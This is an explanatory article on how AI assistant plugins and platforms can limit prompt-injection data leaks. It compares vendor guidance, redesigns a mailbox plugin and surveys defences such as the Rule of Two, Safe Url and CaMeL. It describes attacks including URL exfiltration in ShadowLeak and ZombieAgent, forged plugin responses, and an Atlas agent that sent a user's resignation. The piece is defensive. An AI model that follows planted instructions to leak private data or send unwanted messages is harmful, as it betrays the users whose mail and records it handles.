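Anything a plugin's server stores can leak long after the conversation that produced it. Not storing the data removes that risk but leaves the developer with less evidence for investigating an attack. That evidence matters because most attacks on plugins so far would have been hard for the victim to notice.

Guidance on logging differs. OWASP recommends that developers log and monitor what plugins do, but acknowledges that this limits damage without preventing it. OpenAI also asks for audit logs, but with personal data removed and without raw prompt text unless it is needed. Anthropic bars plugins from collecting conversation data they don't need, "even for logging purposes". Developers can probably satisfy all three by recording which operation ran, for which account, when, and how much data it returned. Such a log would show a burst of forty requests in a minute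 without storing any emails.

The platforms also keep their own records. Anthropic logs the parameters and responses of plugin calls, so an email that the mailbox plugin returns to Claude may remain in those logs even if the plugin's developer stores nothing. A developer can also expose data on its way to the server, because MCP lets developers copy parameters into a web request's headers, where machines along the route can read them. The specification advises against doing this with passwords or personal data.

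OpenAI and Anthropic both require a privacy policy that covers how long a plugin keeps data. Yan and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,038 plugins in the old plugin store linked to legal documents that wouldn't open, so for about a quarter of the plugins, users couldn't find out how long their data would be kept.

### What is on from the start

Users seldom change settings, so most keep the developer's defaults. GitHub, a service where programmers store code, offers a read-only mode, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers report that about 17% of users enable it. This is one of the few measurements in any of the guidance, but it doesn't directly measure leaks. It also doesn't show how many users would keep the mode if GitHub turned it on by default, since many use the service to change code. It does suggest that a safer setting will protect few people if they have to find it themselves.

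Communication between ServiceNow's agents is still on by default, and Costello wants customers to have to opt in to it. He acknowledged to AdExchanger that having a human check each step would undercut the automation customers paid for. Atlassian's Rovo gives customers even less choice because they can't remove it completely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. Leaving a feature off by default has a drawback for its maker, because some users who would have benefited will never discover it. A mailbox plugin could reasonably have reading on and sending off by default, because users who want the assistant to send mail will notice at once that it can't.

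MCP labels tell the assistant's software whether an operation only reads data, can destroy data or reaches the outside world. If a developer supplies no labels, the software should assume that the operation can destroy data and reach the outside world. Many servers have no labels, and programs differ in how strictly they follow this rule. The directories now require labels, and Anthropic attributes 30% of rejections to missing ones. But a dishonest server can label a destructive operation as harmless, so labels can't replace restrictions on what an operation can do.

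### Where the rules disagree

The table compares the advice on four of these choices.

| | OWASP | MCP | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended operations | Avoid them where possible | Servers must check every input | Bans a general operation that hides others from review | Allows free-form queries if the description names the service they go to |
| User confirmation | For high-impact actions | Recommends that users can refuse any call and see its inputs first | For irreversible operations | Always for destructive operations; read-only ones can run without it |
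| Changing descriptions | Calls for signatures | Allows changes and recommends a notice | Must match what the operation does | Must match, and can't point to outside instructions |
| Logs | Log and monitor | Assistant software should log use | Keep audit logs, but remove personal data | No conversation data beyond what the task needs |

The rows on open-ended operations and confirmation matter most for leaks because the platforms' rules there still allow data to get out. Anthropic's condition for free-form queries makes a query's destination clear to the model and the reviewer, but it doesn't limit the query's contents. By the arithmetic above, such a field can carry a whole email.

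Anthropic's confirmation rule treats read-only operations as safe, but they can still leak data even though they can't delete it. Opening a web page changes nothing, so a developer can correctly label it read-only, yet ShadowLeak leaked a name and an address that way. MCP has a separate label for operations that reach the outside world, and OpenAI requires developers to set it. In Anthropic's checklist, only the labels for reading and destroying data determine whether Claude asks for confirmation.

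OpenAI and Anthropic also classify sending an email differently. OpenAI tells developers to label irreversible sends as destructive. Anthropic uses that label for operations that "modify or delete data", which doesn't clearly include sending a message to a stranger. Showing users the inputs before every call, as the Model Context Protocol specification recommends, would in principle cover emails under either definition, but nobody has shown that people would keep reading the inputs after dozens of calls.

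### Redesigning Ines's mailbox plugin

The table applies all ten choices to the plugin described at the start.

| Choice | New design | Leak it stops | Leak it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Reads only the last 24 hours of mail | Old contracts, the doctor's letter | Anything that arrived today |
| Reading and sending | The reader has a read-only token; replies need a second plugin | Sending mail through the reader | Another plugin or the browser as an exit |
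| Parameters | Four standard replies, ten a day, sent together | Whole emails in automatic replies | About 20 bits a day, a little more if silence counts |
| Recipient | Contacts Ines has approved | Replies to a stranger | Replies to a contact whose account an attacker controls |
| Response | Arrival time and whether the sender is approved; full text only when Ines opens a message | Planted text in messages she leaves closed | Planted text in messages she opens |
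| Description | Signed, with her consent to each new version | A silent change | A description that was harmful from the start |
| Token | One for each user | Other people's mail | Her own mail |
| Checks | The server applies every limit above | Guessed identifiers, a model talked out of its limits | Requests within the limits |
| Records | Operation, account, time and amount, for 30 days | Old emails in a break-in | The platform's own copies |
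| Default | Replies start switched off | Leaks by reply from people who never wanted replies | Leaks from those who switch them on |

Ines would hardly notice the separate tokens, the server checks, the shorter records or the read-only permission, so a developer has little excuse for leaving them out. Approving contacts takes her a few minutes a week. The limits on old mail and on full text take away most of what she wanted. Her assistant could still sort the morning's mail and confirm a rehearsal date with a known director, but it couldn't summarise messages she hasn't opened or find last year's contract. A developer might reasonably drop those two limits for most users and keep them for someone whose mailbox contains medical or legal files.

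The sender of the fake supplier's query wanted the salary figures. With the original plugin, the assistant can mail them to any address. The redesigned plugin shows the assistant only that an unapproved sender wrote at 8:14. If Ines opens the message because it looks like a real query, the planted text reaches the model, but the server refuses to return the salary figures because they arrived last month. It would also refuse to send a reply to the attacker.

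The result changes if the accountant sent new figures this morning and Ines has already opened that email in the same conversation. The context window then contains both the figures and the attacker's instructions. The mailbox plugin still offers no way to send the figures to the attacker, but Ines's assistant can also open web pages, and the figures fit easily into a web address. The mailbox plugin's developer has no control over which addresses the assistant opens.

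## Platform rules that limit a leak when the assistant has been deceived

The platform, unlike the plugin's developer, controls which web addresses Ines's assistant opens. The model can only request a page or a plugin call, and the platform's software decides whether to carry out the request. A platform can therefore set rules that hold even after an attacker has deceived the model, as long as ordinary software enforces them and the model can't override them.

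### What filters miss

OpenAI plans for a model that is sometimes fooled because, in its view, filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, which typically used a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

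Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text as data so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does simulated email, banking, Slack and travel tasks while some of the data contains attacks. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers used a lot of computing power, so their results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary criminal would.

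*The Framing Gap* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of filters. A dedicated detector flagged every reworded version of a data-stealing injection and raised no false alarms. The rewordings seem to have been aimed at the assistant rather than the detector, though, so the detector may do worse against someone who studies it. Instructions to the assistant can be fragile. In the same paper, a confidentiality policy that forbade disclosure "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% under a policy that named specific behaviours without that phrase.

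Other filters did worse. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that Meta's detector, Llama Prompt Guard 2, caught only 326 of AgentDojo's 935 planted commands. A guard can also interfere with legitimate work. One in *CT0* (2026) cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 23 to 13 out of 32. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the 95% detection rate vendors advertise would be a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

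### Never all three at once

The most direct rule is to keep an assistant from having access to private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel at the same time. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, because companies can close leaks in their own products but can't protect people who connect tools from several makers. A single tool can also combine all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public reports that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes.

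Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file.

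Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like Ines's. The developer can remove any one of the properties:

- **No untrusted input:** the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders.
- **No private data:** the assistant runs in a test environment without the real mailbox.
- **No free communication:** the assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft.

An assistant can also change its configuration partway through a task. For example, it could research a hotel on the web and then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens the mailbox.

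If software enforces the rule, an outsider's text can't move private data out on its own, but it can still distort the assistant's answers and may be able to trigger other harmful actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email that the company's automated attacker devised against the agent in its Atlas browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. A list of trusted recipients would have allowed that, since the chief executive would be on it.

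David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a stricter rule in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, after reading a stranger's email, Ines's assistant could do only what the stranger could do, which is very little.

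Neither Willison nor Meta measured how much less useful the rule makes an assistant. The loss is large for Ines, because her assistant needs all three properties to handle incoming mail. She would have to approve its actions or give up part of the task.

### Checking data on its way out

A platform can leave all three conditions in place and check outgoing data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how ChatGPT does this for web addresses. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found two problems. Many respectable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to the attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

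OpenAI instead keeps an index of addresses found on the public web by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. Before the assistant opens an address, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the page loads; otherwise, the platform tells the assistant to try another site or shows the user a warning. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it.

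This check is part of a system called Safe Url. According to OpenAI, Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, then either shows it to the user for approval or blocks the request. It covers page visits in Atlas and both searches and page visits in Deep Research. Some harmless links also trigger a request for approval. For example, OpenAI asks for confirmation of every link to sites that ask it not to catalogue them.

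OpenAI says that the check keeps an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. The check doesn't ensure that the page is trustworthy or free of planted instructions.

Even the narrow guarantee has a gap. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. The blog's writer, who reported this type of leak to OpenAI in 2023, notes that an attacker can still leak data by assigning a public page to each letter and digit, as Radware did in ZombieAgent, if the pages are in the index. Any fairly large website probably has the 36 indexed pages this requires.

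He suggests not letting the assistant visit the same web address twice in a session. With 36 pages, this would limit the leak to about 140 bits, or 27 letters and digits, even if the attacker could see the order of the visits. But he points out that an attacker could use thousands of pages. With 4,096, each visit carries 12 bits, so leaking a forty-character home address would take only 18 visits and rarely require a repeat. Limiting the number of unprompted visits would reduce the leak more.

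Checking the assistant's visible answer is a poor substitute for platform rules. *Silent Egress* (2026) studied assistants that automatically preview links. An attacker could trigger an unwanted request about 89% of the time while the user saw an ordinary reply. Checks on the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting a secret across several requests made the leak much less reliable, but could evade a check that looks at each request separately.

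*The Framing Gap* offers some indirect evidence about ChatGPT itself, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, although the model behind it leaked up to 100% of the time through the API. The researchers couldn't tell which of ChatGPT's protections was responsible, and zero leaks in 48 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks Safe Url interrupts.

### Keeping plugins apart

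Plugins that share a conversation can receive one another's data. A platform can prevent this by isolating each plugin. IsolateGPT, which Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner helped to develop, works this way. One agent plans which plugins to call, and separate agents make the calls. The agent that reads the mailbox can't operate the browser, even if an email contains instructions to do so.

The separation protects the plan better than the data. Choi and colleagues point out that later steps can still use whatever an earlier step returned. They demonstrated this with data injection, an attack that contains no command. The attacker's text imitates the layout of a plugin's response, so the model mistakes part of it for trusted information. For example, a single email from a stranger can look to the model like two emails, one of them from a colleague. The assistant then carries out the user's request using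 information the attacker supplied.

On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent with no added defence and 40.7% against IsolateGPT. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, against which AgentDojo's older planted commands almost never worked (0.2%), so those commands are no longer very useful for testing a defence.

ChatGPT's apps still share one conversation. OpenAI runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. This restricts what an app can send out, but the model can still copy data from one app into a request to another. Fully separating the apps would prevent Ines from doing some of the things she linked her plugins for, such as checking a date in an email against her calendar.

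### Tracking where data came from

A platform can let plugins exchange data more safely if it records where each piece of data came from. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL on this principle in 2025.

1. A planning model sees only her request, not her mail. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, picks out the relevant messages, looks up the time and sends the replies.
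2. A second model reads the emails and answers narrow questions about them, such as whether a message asks about the rehearsal. It has no plugins.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps a label on every value and checks the labels before each plugin call.

An instruction in an email to look up the salaries has no effect, because the program has no such step. The attacker could still get a reply by persuading the second model that his email is about the rehearsal, which the labels are meant to catch.

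*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels. One records integrity, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other confidentiality, either public (L) or secret (H). When the software combines two values x and y into z, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

Suppose a web address from a stranger's email is labeled untrusted and not secret (U, L), and the accountant's salary figure is labeled trusted and secret (T, H). Adding the figure to the address makes the address untrusted and secret (U, H). A rule against sending secret data to an untrusted destination then blocks the request, however persuasive the email was. The software can instead replace the two confidentiality labels with a list of the people allowed to read each value, so the accountant could still receive the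 figure.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), works in a similar way, and its developers report that agents using it complete only modestly fewer tasks. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES against malicious tools optimised to attract agents. The agent still called those tools more than 80% of the time, but only 11.1% to 22.9% of the attacks achieved their goal. The experiment shows that a platform can contain a deceived agent, though this version did so incompletely. The test used one model, GLM-4.6, and one set of rules.

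Enforcing rules outside the model also works without labels on every value. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against written policies. *guardscope* (2026) reports only one known published test of such a monitor against an attacker who adapted. That test used a single attack template against Progent, and the defence held. Choi's data injections, a different kind of attack, succeeded against Progent 22.2% of the time.

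*Bounded Agents* (2026) went further by assuming that the attacker controlled the model completely. The researchers inserted malicious tool calls directly and tested whether the surrounding rules would stop them. They observed no successful data theft in AgentDojo's four areas. Better-worded injections wouldn't change this result, because the test already gave the attacker control of the model. Better-chosen tool calls might change it. In 14 cases, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's legitimate task, so the rules couldn't distinguish the two.

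### The price in completed tasks

The table gives the AgentDojo results. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) collects the figures for CaMeL and Progent against planted commands from earlier work.

| Defence | Reported in | Tasks completed, without → with | Successful attacks, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | *CT0* | 72% → 41% | 25% → 6% |
| Progent, planted commands | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | 79.4% → 76.3% | 39.9% → 1.0% |
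| Progent, data injection | Choi and colleagues | 86.5% → 81.4% | 49.1% → 22.2% |
| Random tags on field names, data injection | Choi and colleagues | 86.5% → 83.3% | 49.1% → 28.7% |
| CaMeL | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | 84% → 77% | Security by proof |
| CaMeL in strict mode, data injection | Choi and colleagues | 86.5% → 36.5% | 49.1% → 0% |
| Rules outside the model | *Bounded Agents* | 13.9 points lower | No data theft observed |

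The rows come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The two CaMeL rows need the most explanation, since one shows a 7-point drop in completed tasks and the other a 50-point drop. Strict mode also tracks what someone can infer from the assistant's choices. If the program replies only when the accountant's email mentions a pay rise, the reply reveals the pay rise. Choi and colleagues also extended CaMeL's rules to cover the final answer to the user, which may have blocked more honest tasks.

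They also ran CaMeL in its normal mode, where 23.1% of the data injections succeeded. They traced this to a programming error that dropped the labels when the second model extracted a value, and reported it to CaMeL's developers. Even when a proof covers the design, a mistake in the code can still let data out.

Planning before reading seems to provide much of the protection against planted commands. *SPA* (2026) tested a system that plans first, with its flow control switched off, and attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time, but the system completed only 53.0% of ordinary tasks.

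AgentDojo's tasks are also clearer than many real requests. When Ines tells the assistant to "deal with whatever is simple", the steps depend on what the emails contain, so a planner that hasn't seen the emails can't list the steps in advance. She would have to make specific requests, which OpenAI recommends anyway.

### Asking the user

Confirmation lets a person stop an action that can't be judged by rules alone. In *Bounded Agents*, the loss in completed tasks fell from 13.9 to 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions. Real people may do worse than the simulation.

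People do approve warnings without reading them, but how often is unclear. Meta lists users blindly confirming a warning as one way its rule can fail, and OpenAI says that frequent warnings train people to click through them, though neither gives a rate.

Careful reading may not protect users either. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) that ask for approval by default before they run a command. In one attack, they forged a project maintainer's recommendation of a fix. The agent believed it and gave it as its reason, so the user saw a sensible explanation. Choi and colleagues judged from what the agents displayed that users would probably approve. An automatic checker they tested flagged 14 of 108 data injections for human review, but gave the right reason for only one.

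A confirmation is more useful if ordinary software, rather than the model, writes it and shows the actual recipient and data. Even then, an attacker can have the model encode the data first, as Radware did, so that the user sees only an unreadable string. A platform could reasonably refuse to send text that neither it nor the user can read.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that approval limits only the action it covers. If Ines refuses to approve a message, the assistant has still read the salary figures and may be able to disclose them through another permitted route.

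Companies are also under pressure to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic has made Claude Code's auto mode, which requests fewer approvals, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Willison in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

### Switching tools off

A restricted mode removes one of the three conditions while it is on. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's accounts. OpenAI suggests it for holiday research that doesn't need a login. If a hotel's page contains a planted instruction, the agent can't use the browser to reach the user's webmail, because the browser isn't signed in. The mode doesn't protect what the user types into the conversation.

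Watch Mode keeps the tools available but supervises their use. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as requiring explicit confirmation of sensitive actions such as messages and payments, so it has the same weaknesses as any confirmation step. OpenAI also introduced a setting called Lockdown Mode in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft*.

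Switching a tool off gives a stronger guarantee than a filter, because the model can't use a tool that the platform won't run, though any task that needs the tool will fail. Logged-out browsing wouldn't help with Ines's morning mail. Turning off web access while the assistant reads the mail would suit her better, since she rarely needs both at once. But she would have to know about the setting, and few people turn on protections that are off by default.

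### The HR email under each rule

The HR email comes from ShadowLeak, Radware's attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, which leaked an employee's name and address in a URL.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the HR email? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Yes | Deep Research had all three properties, so it would have needed approval or lost one of them |
| Safe Url | Very probably | An address containing the employee's details would not be in the public index |
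| Separate plugins | Perhaps | The user asked for every source to be checked, so the plan might have included the web |
| Data labels | Yes, with the right rules | The details came from a private mailbox and the destination from a stranger |
| Confirmation | Uncertain | The user might have seen only an encoded string and a plausible reason for sending it |
| Web access off | Yes | The assistant couldn't have opened the address |

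Safe Url would have a harder time stopping Radware's later attack, which uses ready-made links, if those links were public. Data labels would still work if the strict rules covered which links the assistant opens, since the stolen text would determine that choice.

The same rules apply to the case that defeated Ines's redesigned mailbox plugin, where the accountant's new figures and the fake supplier's instructions share a context window. Safe Url would stop the assistant from putting the figures into a new web address. It wouldn't stop another plugin from emailing the figures to a stranger who asked for them while posing as the theatre's director, because that reply involves no web address. A list of permitted readers would stop the reply if ordinary software took the sender's address from the mail system. If the assistant had to judge who wrote the email, the stranger could fool it by signing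 the director's name.

### Solved or contained

Security specialists disagree about whether platforms will always need such rules. On 1 November 2025, mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog post, complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were still saying that prompt injection can be fixed. Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes it hard to offer deterministic guarantees, which hold every time. The company still hopes that people will come to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, and aims to achieve this by continuing to train the model against its automated attacker.

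In the same month, David C of the NCSC gave a more fundamental reason for doubt. People often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database can treat some input as data and never as a command. A language model doesn't make this distinction and only predicts the next token. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can always, in principle, trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly through safeguards that don't depend on a model.

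Some outside experts are more critical of OpenAI's approach. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that automated testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, and that prompt injection could be called a feature because these models work by following text.

CaMeL's developers, by contrast, can point to a proof. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Damianakis and Psounis say the field now broadly regards prompt injection as containable but not solvable in practice. They note that even the strongest guarantees by design cover only the flow of control and data, and leave the model as easy to confuse as before. A user who cares only that her doctor's letter stays private may not mind a confused model if the platform can't send the letter anywhere. OpenAI's check on web addresses is a small example, because the software requires an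 exact match even if the model has been deceived.

Meta presents its rule as necessary until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse injections, and doesn't predict when that will be. David C advises that, in the meantime, a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
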